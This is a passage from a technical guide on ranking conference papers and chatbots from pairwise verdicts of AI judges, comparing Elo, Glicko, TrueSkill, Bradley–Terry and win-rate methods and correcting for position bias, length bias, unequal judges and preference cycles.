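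*am-ELO* (2025) replaces the running updates with a single maximum-likelihood fit to all the results. The fitted model is Bradley–Terry with extra terms for differences between annotators. The "Elo" scores that Kargi and Salinas report are also Bradley–Terry strengths, converted to the Elo scale. "Elo" on a leaderboard can therefore refer to the update rule or only to the scale, and it is worth checking which.

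### Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo moves a newcomer and an established item by the same amount, even though much less is known about the newcomer. Glicko, another chess rating system, also gives each item a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain its rating is. Glicko moves uncertain ratings further and gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain.

For example, suppose a new paper with a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 350 beats an established paper with a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 50. The new paper gains 175 points, and its deviation falls to 248. The established paper loses only 5 points. Elo with K = 32 would have moved each rating by 16 points.

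TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for matching players on Xbox Live, also stores a mean and an uncertainty for each item. Like Thurstone's model, it assumes that performance is normally distributed around skill. It updates both numbers using Bayes' rule. With the settings in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), every item starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. If two new items are compared and ties aren't allowed, the winner's mean rises to about 29.1, the loser's falls to about 20.9, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2.

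Neither system removes order dependence. If two new papers with deviations of 350 beat each other once, and Glicko updates after each result, the second winner finishes 133 points ahead. This lead means little because the deviations are still about 260, but readers wouldn't see that on a leaderboard that shows only the ratings. If Glicko instead processes both results together, both papers stay at 1500. Updates get smaller as the uncertainty shrinks, so later results override earlier ones less than they do with a fixed K.

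These systems are most useful when items keep arriving and each needs a provisional score immediately. They can also guide adaptive pairing while a tournament is running. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* prefers TrueSkill for this kind of growing pool. After one new model joined, DeepSeek V3's existing score moved from 1963 to 1981 under Bradley–Terry and from 492.0 to 489.4 under TrueSkill. This is limited evidence for TrueSkill, because the two scales have different units and raising every Bradley–Terry score by the same amount would not change any prediction.

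For the conference, refitting Bradley–Terry after each batch of late submissions takes little computation, so speed is no reason to prefer running updates. It is still worth keeping track of the uncertainty in each paper's score. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking items by the lower end of their uncertainty interval instead of their estimated score. This keeps a paper with a few lucky wins from jumping to the top, but it disadvantages good papers that have had few comparisons.

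### Win rates

An item's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a balanced round robin, ranking by win rate gives the same order as Bradley–Terry. The orders can differ when items face different opponents, or face the same opponents different numbers of times.

Random pairing adds only modest error to win counts. Suppose paper strengths in the conference pool follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Over 28 comparisons, the random choice of opponents shifts an average paper's win count by about 1.1 wins (one standard deviation), while chance in the verdicts shifts it by about 2.4. Bradley–Terry can largely correct for the opponents but not for the verdicts, so it improves the ranking only somewhat. The correction matters much more after a Swiss tournament.

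Dropping ties can also unbalance a round robin. In an example from Hariri and colleagues, model X solves six of eight questions, Y solves five and Z solves two. Each question compares every pair of models, and two models tie if both are right or both are wrong. Without the ties, X beats Y 3–2 and Z 6–2, and Y beats Z 3–0. X has the most wins and the highest win rate, but Bradley–Terry puts Y about 5 Elo points ahead because Y never lost to Z. Repeating these results any number of times doesn't change this.

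If each tie counts as half a win, every pair again has eight comparisons. X then has 10.5 wins, Y has 9 and Z has 4.5, and Bradley–Terry ranks them in the same order. Organisers of a round robin should therefore keep the ties if they want the ranking to reflect overall win rates.

### Copeland counts

A Copeland count is the number of opponents an item beats in a majority of their comparisons, minus the number it loses to. Papers A, B and C in the earlier example score +2, 0 and −2. An 8–7 result counts as much as 15–0, which protects the ranking from a few very lopsided results but discards information about how close each pair was. If each pair meets at most once, as most do in the conference pool, a Copeland count is wins minus losses.

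*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) analyses a version in which a judge compares every pair of texts in both orders. For each pair, a text scores +1 for winning both comparisons, −1 for losing both and 0 for a split. If each verdict is wrong with probability ε, the best of N texts gets its correct score with probability (1 − ε)^(2(N−1)). With a 10% error rate, this probability is 15% for ten texts and 2% for twenty.

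Li concludes that Copeland rankings scale poorly, but a text can still rank first even if its score is not exact. Under Li's assumptions, the random error in a score grows with the square root of the pool size, while the range of scores grows in proportion to the pool size. A larger round robin therefore makes neighbouring texts harder to tell apart but places each text more precisely relative to the whole pool.

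### Studies comparing the methods

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) has the most relevant comparison for AI judges. Remeli and Hardt used the verdicts of a small judge, gpt-oss-20b, to rank language models, and compared each ranking with the models' accuracy on questions with known answers. The table gives Kendall correlations, with the number of ranked models in brackets.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Win rate | TrueSkill | Elo |
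|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (12) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GPQA Diamond (10) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| SimpleQA (11) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K (27) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| BBH (13) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Bradley–Terry had the highest mean, but its advantage over win rates was tiny. The two differed by at most two correctly ordered pairs of models on any benchmark. TrueSkill's lead on GPQA Diamond was also only two pairs. The clearest difference was on GSM8K, where Elo misordered 22 more of the 351 pairs than Bradley–Terry did.

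An earlier study, *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), gave a more mixed result. It used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where 57 models had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons each, and from a balanced set of 11 models with just over 500 each. The study checked whether each ranking preserved the order of chains in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. On the Arena data, Bradley–Terry did so for 77% of chains, Elo for 68% and Glicko for 57%.

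Elo best predicted how many held-out comparisons each model would win, scoring 0.90 out of 1, against 0.88 for Glicko and 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley–Terry's lower score to uneven data, and say the method overrated GPT-4 Turbo. The overrating is surprising because that model had more than 16,000 wins and losses, and a Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's total wins in the data it was fitted to. On the balanced data, all the methods scored 0.87 or 0.88.

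They nevertheless advise against Elo because it was sensitive to K and to the order of comparisons. Two runs, each averaging over 10,000 orders, ranked a pair of models differently. Averaging over that many orders should leave a random error of less than a point, so the two models were probably almost tied, and the disagreement doesn't show that averaging fails. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets, where models with few comparisons might otherwise rank too high. A mild penalty on Bradley–Terry strengths addresses the same problem.

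In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted each vote in three Arena datasets from the ratings just before it. Elo was a median of 3.6 percentage points less accurate than Glicko-2 (a later version of Glicko), TrueSkill and Bradley–Terry, which were about equally accurate. But they updated the Bradley–Terry ratings as votes came in, using a formula of the same form as Elo's, so the gap between those two is probably due to the step size and the handling of ties rather than the underlying models.

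Ties made up 30–40% of the votes, and leaving them out of the rating updates improved Elo's accuracy by a relative 3% on average. The other systems gained about 1% or less. Ties were more common on very easy prompts and on those with objective answers, but closely rated models were barely more likely to tie than others. This last finding contradicts both the Elo update, which moves the ratings of tied models closer together, and the tie models in the previous section, which treat ties as most likely between equally strong models.

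Hariri and colleagues made the broadest comparison, applying 72 ranking methods to 20 models on mathematics problems. Each model tried every problem 80 times, and the researchers derived wins from right and wrong answers, without a judge. On each of the four benchmarks, between 19 and 34 methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy did. When the team pooled the benchmarks, Elo with ties counted as draws was among the methods that agreed least with the rest. Most reasonable methods agree when data are complete and plentiful, so the choice matters mainly when comparisons are few or uneven.

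### Choosing a rule

- For fixed items such as papers, fit Bradley–Terry with a mild penalty after all the verdicts are in.
- If every pair has met equally often and only the order matters, count wins, with ties as half.
- If items keep arriving and need scores immediately, use Glicko or TrueSkill, and refit Bradley–Terry periodically if the items themselves don't change.
- Use the Elo update when skill really does change over time. If a fixed pool needs Elo ratings for some other reason, average over at least 100 orders and report K.

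## Correcting for answer order, style and unequal judges

If a judge favours the paper listed first, or the longer one, that preference biases the rating model's scores, and more comparisons don't remove the bias. Organisers can add terms to the Bradley–Terry model that estimate such biases and subtract them. This works well for answer order, which the organisers control. Correcting for length is harder because length is a property of the paper itself, and correcting for a bias that several judges share is hardest.

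### Detecting position bias

The simplest test for an order effect is to run the same pair in both orders and check whether paper A has the same probability of winning each time. Suppose a judge would prefer A with probability 0.60 (0.405 in log-odds) if order had no effect, and coming first adds 0.8 to a paper's log-odds.

| | Log-odds for A | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 1.205 | 0.769 |
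| B listed first | −0.395 | 0.403 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.348 | 0.586 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.405 | 0.600 |

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders, as Qian and colleagues do before every fit, puts A's win probability slightly too close to 0.5. Averaging the log-odds recovers the correct value of 0.60, because the position effect shifts the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. The position effect is half the difference between the two log-odds, or 0.8. Averaging log-odds needs care with very confident judges, since a reported probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

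If the judge returns only verdicts, the organisers can show it each pair in both orders and count flips, where it picks the same position both times and so changes its preferred paper. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, the flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama 3 8B.

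Random errors also cause flips, so flips alone don't prove position bias. If each verdict is wrong with probability ε regardless of order, the two verdicts conflict with probability 2ε(1 − ε), as Li shows. An error rate of 14% would produce GPT-OSS-120B's 24% flip rate. The direction of the flips is more informative, since random errors favour each position equally often. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o mini, which judged the ICLR papers for Zhang and colleagues, chose the second position in 273 of 300 flips. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 795, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106. Li, who tested six models on texts such as slogans, poems and abstracts, found similar error rates whether the better text came first or second. Organisers therefore need to measure the bias for their own judge and material.

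Position bias matters most in close comparisons, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports. For example, a constant shift of 0.8 in log-odds changes the judge's favourite only in pairs where the better paper's true win rate is below 69%. A judge that always picks its favourite would reverse its choice on all of those pairs when the order is swapped. Counting each reversal as a tie would then hide differences of up to 139 Elo points.

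### Swapping, random order and a fitted order term

Running every pair in both orders balances position exactly, but the conference organisers could then compare only 50,000 different pairs with a budget of 100,000 calls.

Randomising the order requires no extra comparisons and balances position on average. With 28 comparisons per paper and a position effect of 0.8, some papers will still come first more often than others by chance, which shifts scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15, or 26 Elo points. This is small compared with the standard error of about 0.4 from the verdicts. The organisers can avoid most of the shift by listing each paper first in half of its comparisons.

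A fitted order term estimates the position effect from the data:

log-odds that i, listed first, beats j = θi − θj + β

A positive β means that the judge favours the first position. In the logistic regression described earlier, β is the constant, so estimating it requires no extra comparisons. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, credit the idea to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver and work out when the data can separate the effect of order from that of quality. If the comparisons connect the whole pool, the data can do this as long as the judge compared at least one pair in both orders, or compared some three papers all with one another. The data cannot do this if, for example, the organisers compare new papers only with reference papers and always list the reference first. The references might then win often because they are better or because the judge favours the first position.

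Swapping and randomising stop any paper from gaining an advantage, but they also shrink the gaps between scores. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect. If D is the judge's probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its probability of picking the second, then for pairs close in quality the fitted gap is about 1 − D² times the true gap. A position effect of 0.8 gives D = 0.38, so gaps shrink by about 14%, as in the table above. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% of the gap remains.

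With one judge and a balanced tournament, this shrinkage affects the spread of the scores much more than their order. But it is uneven, since the same position effect of 0.8 shrinks a gap of 3 by only 9%. As Cai and colleagues point out, Bradley–Terry strengths therefore generally can't fit the averaged probabilities exactly. Fitting an order term avoids the problem if the position effect is the same for every pair.

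Liu and colleagues tested the term on 65,208 judgments from four sets of chatbot comparisons, each with 10 to 20 judges. Giving each judge its own position term reduced the log loss on new verdicts, a measure of prediction error, by 14–23%. The effect on rankings was smaller. Among six chatbots on the MT-Bench benchmark, the only change was that GPT-4 moved ahead of claude-v1 into first place, as in the human ranking. Remeli and Hardt likewise found that correcting for bias hardly changed their model rankings.

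The order term matters more when the order is unbalanced. Cai and colleagues ran a test in which only 5% of the comparisons reversed the usual order. A fit without the term became much worse at predicting human votes, while fits with it remained stable.

For the conference, it is probably best to balance the answer order, fit β, and judge a few hundred pairs in both orders. Those pairs would show whether one constant describes the judge's bias and help diagnose circular preferences, which order effects can cause.

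### Terms for length, formatting and model family

Chatbot leaderboards applied the same kind of regression to style in 2024. AlpacaEval introduced a length-controlled win rate, and Chatbot Arena added a ranking that controls for length and formatting such as headings and lists. Both methods estimate how much judges or voters reward style, then compare systems as if their answers had the same style.

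The model that Liu and colleagues propose combines several such terms. If judge k compares answers from systems a and b, with a listed first:

log-odds that a beats b = γk(θa − θb) + βk + λk L + φk F

- L is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' lengths, divided by its standard deviation. It is positive if a's answer is longer.
- F is 1 if only a comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only b does, and 0 otherwise.
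- βk, λk and φk measure how strongly judge k responds to position, length and family.
- γk measures how strongly the judge responds to quality. With a single judge, it can be set to 1.

A formatting term has the same form as the length term but uses a difference in formatting, such as the difference in the number of headings, instead of L. The fit maximises the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood, with these log-odds in place of θa − θb and each tie counted as half a win. The fitted θ values are the corrected scores.

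Length and family made much less difference than position in the four datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the position term reduced the log loss from 0.615 to 0.529, and adding the length and family terms reduced it only to 0.522.

The family term is meant to detect judges that favour models related to them, but the data can't always identify it. Suppose two model families each supply one chatbot and one judge, and both judges rate the chatbots as even. The chatbots may be equal, or the first may deserve to win 73% of the time, with the judge from its family biased against it and the other judge biased towards the second chatbot. Liu and colleagues show that both explanations fit the data equally well. Adding a judge from a third family, unrelated to either chatbot, makes it possible to tell the explanations apart.

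### When correcting for length removes quality

A chatbot's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so repeated contests between the same two chatbots show how the verdicts change with length. But a paper being judged has only one length, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that no number of comparisons between items of fixed length can separate a length bias from quality.

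Suppose a long paper beats a short one 73% of the time. The long paper may be stronger by 1.0 in log-odds, or it may be stronger by only 0.4 and get a bonus of 0.6 for its length. Changing the length coefficient and adjusting every paper's strength to match leaves all the predicted win rates the same. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of the coefficient fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

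Software still reports a single corrected score because the penalty on large strengths selects one of the solutions that fit equally well. The correction treats any part of the scores that rises with length as bias, which is right only if length and quality are unrelated. If some papers are longer because they contain more experiments, the correction lowers their scores for including those experiments.

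Xu, Zeng and colleagues first tested the correction on pools where the assumption held by design. Each pool had 30 answers made of true and false statements, and about half also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o mini always preferred the one with the extra clauses, although judges penalised obvious filler. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the ranking identified 50% of the five best answers before the correction and 82% after it. The correction also raised this share by at least 20 percentage points for four other inexpensive judges, but it didn't help frontier models. For a simulated judge with no length bias, it reduced the share from 86% to 79%.

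The correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and it did harm once the correlation passed a threshold of between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. This helps explain why it improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes worse answers with superficial appeal, but made them worse on SummEval and Nectar.

There are two ways to check or avoid the assumption. One is to use anchors, such as papers that experts have already assessed, and keep the correction only if it improves agreement with the anchors. With at least ten anchors, this rule never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 test decisions, although the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The other is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content and fit one strength to both. Length then varies within an item, so the comparisons can show how much the judge rewards it.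 The conference organisers could do this with two summaries of each paper, which would measure the judge's preference for wordiness without penalising papers for having more experiments.

### Weighting judges by how well they discriminate

Organisers who use several judges have to decide how much weight each one gets. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate this from the comparisons. They give each judge a discrimination parameter γk:

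P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γk(θi − θj)))

When one paper is stronger by 1.0, a judge with γ = 2 picks it 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a judge with γ = 1 and 56% for one with γ = 0.25. For close pairs, the information in a verdict is proportional to γ², so one verdict from a judge with γ = 2 gives as much information as four from a judge with γ = 1.

Qian and colleagues' BT-σ model replaces γk with 1/σk and uses the judges' probabilities instead of their verdicts. Both methods estimate the item scores and the judge parameters together, without human labels. They need at least two judges, because with only one, doubling γ and halving every θ leaves every prediction the same.

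Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ on three datasets, with the same eight judges they used to compare hard and soft fits. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat has six replies in each of 60 conversations. The third dataset was seven questions from NovelEval, a search benchmark. The table gives rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Average win probability | Bradley–Terry, equal weights | BT-σ |
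|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 45.2 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Topical-Chat | 54.6 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| NovelEval | 43.6 | 45.3 | 46.9 |

Weighting the judges added 1.1 to 1.6 points, but most of the total gain came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, scored about the same as the weighted jury on SummEval (50.4) and better on Topical-Chat (63.7). Weighting is therefore most useful when the organisers have no human labels to identify the best judge with.

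Xu, Tan and colleagues found a larger effect on Chatbot Arena, with ten judges and 20 chatbots. Weighting the judges equally gave a rank correlation with human votes of 0.970, and their model raised it to 0.996. The model also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, almost tied with Claude-v1. Their scores were 0.728 and 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21. The average confidence interval narrowed from 0.278 to 0.264, but the range of the scores shrank by about a third, so the narrower intervals don't mean the ranking became more precise.

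### How more data can make a wrong model more certain

Xu, Tan and colleagues also simulated judges with different values of γ and fitted a model that assumed γ was the same for all of them. As the number of comparisons grew, the model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less and less often, because the intervals narrowed while the error from treating the judges as equal remained. Intervals from the model with a separate γ for each judge still contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

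Liu and colleagues' own model has the same weakness if it omits another bias. They simulated judges with position, length and family biases and fitted a model that included only γ. Its 95% intervals for win probabilities contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000.

Leaving position out of the model also makes some judges look less discriminating than they are. When Liu and colleagues added a position term in one test, Llama 4 Scout's estimated γ rose from 0.36 to 0.67. On another dataset, adding the term moved Mixtral 8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. Averaging over both orders only partly corrected the problem for Llama 4 Scout. Its estimate was still 54% of the value from a fit with a position term, compared with 93% for the median judge, so the problem is serious only for strongly biased judges. Organisers who plan to drop the least discriminating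 judges should fit a position term first.

### When judges share a bias

Models that weight judges have no outside standard of quality. A judge gets a high γ if the fitted scores explain its verdicts well, but those scores are estimated from the same judges' verdicts. Suppose two judges rank papers by length, a third ranks them by quality, and length is unrelated to quality. The fitted scores would follow length, so the two biased judges would get high values of γ and the third would get a value near zero.

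Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth, their method can't tell when a consistent majority of judges is biased and the minority is correct. Their results suggest that the method measures consistency better than accuracy. On SummEval, 1/σk correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences were circular, but only at 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with humans.

In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a coding question with two answers: A is correct but terse, and B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A with probability 0.62, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it with probability 0.15. Pooling the three gives A a win rate of 31%, and collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Adjusting the judges' γ values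 can't represent this disagreement, because a positive γ changes how strongly a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer but not which answer that is.

Their model adds a term for systematic disagreement:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γk(θi − θj) + uk(vi − vj)

Here v describes a quality on which judges differ, such as technical correctness, and uk is how much judge k values it. The model can use several such terms. In a simulation with six judges who were reliable on mathematics and three who were reliable on coding, the model recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for a model with only γ and none for equal weighting.

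The extra term can reveal a disagreement but can't resolve it, so the consensus score in the coding example still puts B first. The model also performed poorly when Yu and colleagues added a source that favoured one group of chatbots and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges combined. On Chatbot Arena, the new ranking correlated at only 0.17 with the ranking before the addition, compared with 0.06 for the model with only γ. On one of the four datasets, every method produced a negative correlation.

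Human comparisons can provide a standard for correcting the AI judges' scores. One version of the method in *DIAL* multiplies the judges' consensus scores by a single factor fitted to human votes. With 20 chatbots, it estimates one number from the human votes instead of the 19 that a human-only ranking requires, so it needs far fewer votes. But multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change the order of the scores, so a shared bias in the ranking remains. Another version fits the human and AI comparisons together and chooses their relative weight by how well the result predicts held-out human votes. When Cai and colleagues limited the AI judgments to 2,000, this version kept improving as they added human votes, while the single-factor version barely changed.

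The conference organisers could therefore ask reviewers to compare a random sample of pairs and use those comparisons to fit the rating model. They could separately check some pairs where all the AI judges chose the longer paper, since the judges' agreement is weakest as evidence when a known bias would also explain it.

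## When the judge's preferences form cycles

Even with corrections for answer order, style and unequal judges, a rating model still assumes that one number per paper can reproduce the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Such a cycle may come from chance, position bias, or a judge that weighs several qualities against one another.

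### Transitivity and its weaker forms

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. When a judge's verdicts vary, transitivity has to be defined using win rates, and there are several such definitions, some stricter than others. Suppose A beats B 67% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time.

| Condition | A's required win rate over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
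| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 67%, the larger of the other two rates |
| Bradley–Terry | Exactly 80% |

A rate of 75% would break only the Bradley–Terry rule, and a model with a differently shaped curve could still fit it. A rate of 60% is more serious because it would also break strong transitivity. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that strong transitivity holds in every model that gives each item a fixed score and adds independent noise of the same kind to each, including Thurstone's. A rate below 50% means the preferences form a cycle.

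Xu and colleagues give a mild example from their round robin of 20 chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

### A cycle that the scores hide

Suppose a judge compares each pair among three papers 15 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 to 5. Every paper wins 15 of its 30 comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength. The organisers would see a three-way tie and might wrongly conclude that the judge can't tell the papers apart, when it has a two-to-one preference in every pair.

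A chi-square test compares the table of wins with the model's predictions. With equal strengths, the model predicts 7.5 wins for each side of each pair. The squared difference between observed and predicted wins, divided by the prediction, is (2.5)²/7.5 = 0.83 for each of the six cells, which adds up to 5.0. The degrees of freedom equal the number of pairs compared minus the number of free strengths, or 3 − 2 = 1, because one of the three strengths only sets the zero point. A judge that followed the model would produce a misfit at least this large about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025).

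With 20–10 results, the same win rates would give a chi-square of 10 and a p-value of about 0.002. With few comparisons, the test can detect only large misfits. In the earlier variant where A beat both B and C but beat C by only 9 to 6, the chi-square is 1.1 and p is about 0.29, so chance could easily explain the mismatch.

A poor fit doesn't show what caused it. Suppose the three papers are equally good, the judge picks whichever comes first 67% of the time, and the organisers always list A before B, B before C and C before A. The expected result is the 10–5 cycle. A model with an order term would fit the table perfectly, but so would a real cycle with no position bias. Judging each pair in both orders would distinguish the two.

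The test also assumes that the 15 verdicts on a pair are independent, but they are not if the judge always returns the same verdict.

### How a judge with consistent standards can produce a cycle

*TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that repeatedly revise their own output, gives an example with three items scored on three qualities. Here the items are papers, and the qualities are novelty, rigour and clarity.

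| Quality | Scores 0.9 | Scores 0.6 | Scores 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | C | B |
| Rigour | B | A | C |
| Clarity | C | B | A |

A judge that prefers whichever paper is better on more qualities picks B over A, C over B and A over C, although all three papers average 0.6. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with qualities in place of voters. A system that accepted every revision the judge preferred could go from A to B to C and back to A forever.

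Cycles can arise between systems in the same way, with prompts taking the place of qualities. Chatbot A may beat B on most prompts, B may beat C on most, and C may beat A on most, even if the judge ranks the answers to each prompt consistently. A cycle between systems is therefore weak evidence that the judge is inconsistent.

### Counting cycles in a large pool

In a round robin with one verdict per pair, win totals are enough to count the cycles. If item i has sᵢ wins, the number of three-item cycles is:

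T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2

Five papers with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins form ten triples, of which 10 − 7 = 3 are cycles. Five papers can have at most 5 cycles, so Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend this coefficient as a quick check that needs no rating model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* instead counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a valid ranking, with ties allowed. For the three-paper cycle above, that number is one.

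The conference pool is too sparse for either count, but 100,000 random pairs would contain about 3,600 triples of papers in which the judge had compared every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show that the share of cycles among these complete triples is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full round robin. This requires random pairing, whereas a Swiss tournament mostly compares papers of similar strength, where cycles are more common.

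The organisers need a benchmark for that share, because chance alone produces many cycles. Three coin-flip verdicts form a cycle 25% of the time. Even if a judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly and the papers' strengths have a standard deviation of 1, about 15% of triples with one verdict per pair are cycles. The organisers could simulate verdicts from the fitted strengths and compare the simulated share with the observed one. A difference of about one percentage point would mean little, since estimation error spreads the fitted strengths slightly too far apart. An observed share several points above the simulated one would suggest that one scale is not enough to describe the judge's preferences.

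Pokharel and colleagues also measured how the share of triples that formed cycles changed with pool size. In a simulation with equally spaced strengths, the share fell towards zero as the pool grew, because most triples then contained items far apart in strength. When three small models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the share stayed roughly constant. This contrast is little evidence about the models, because the smaller pools were random subsets of the larger ones, and random subsets have the same expected share of cycles for any judge.

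### Cycles on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues measured inconsistency on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, using four groups of three chatbots chosen by how far apart the chatbots were. They averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They counted a prompt as non-transitive if its three results conflicted, including conflicts that involved a tie, such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C.

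The table gives the percentage of non-transitive prompts, with the figure without the tie band in brackets.

| Group of chatbots | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0 (0.3) | 21.4 (1.1) |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0 (1.2) | 22.5 (0.3) |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0 (1.0) | 22.9 (1.9) |
| All three close | 8.5 (2.9) | 20.9 (2.0) |

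Most of the cases in the main results, 4–8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, were broken ties, although these figures are often read as rates of cycles. Without the tie band, neither judge's rate exceeded 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had such a strong position bias that swapping the order reversed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging the two orders gave many results near 50%, which were counted as ties within the tie band.

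GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when the chatbots were closely matched, both in these four groups and across all triples of the 20 chatbots. Position bias accounted for most of the inconsistency. In the group where all three chatbots were closely matched, changing the order of the answers left all three preferences unchanged on 217 prompts, and the preferences were non-transitive on only one of those. They were non-transitive on 67 of the other 588 prompts, where order changed at least one preference. Averaging over both orders instead of assigning the order at random reduced GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17–44%.

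Xu and colleagues found no cycles among whole systems when they averaged over both orders. When they used one randomly chosen call per comparison instead, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5 72B, Yi 34B and Claude 3 Opus.

### Checklists, written reasoning and ties

The team also tried six judging prompts with GPT-4 Turbo on the group where all three chatbots were close. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 805.

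| Instructions to the judge | Order changed no preference | Non-transitive, with tie band | Non-transitive, without tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Answer directly, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reason in writing | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reason, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reason, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reason, with checklist and ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

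A checklist of yes-or-no questions made almost no difference to direct answers. Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but roughly doubled the number of non-transitive prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's shifting criteria. Another possible explanation is that the judge is more certain after reasoning. When its verdicts in the two orders disagree, their average would then be close to 50%, creating a tie that conflicts with the other results.

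The effect of allowing ties depends on how they are counted. Compared with reasoning alone, allowing ties slightly reduced the number of non-transitive prompts, from 153 to 144, when the tie band was used, but almost doubled it without the band. These results don't support a general rule against ties, but organisers who allow them should report broken ties separately from cycles.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

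Both judges are old. The GPT-4 Turbo version dates from November 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is from an earlier generation. More recent studies mostly find few cycles in stable verdicts, but they count cycles differently.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, each with two prompt layouts. It counted cycles only in triples where all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped. Cycles made up at most 1.7% of these triples in any of the eight settings, and four settings had none. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples met this condition, depending on the setting, so unstable verdicts were a much bigger problem than cycles.

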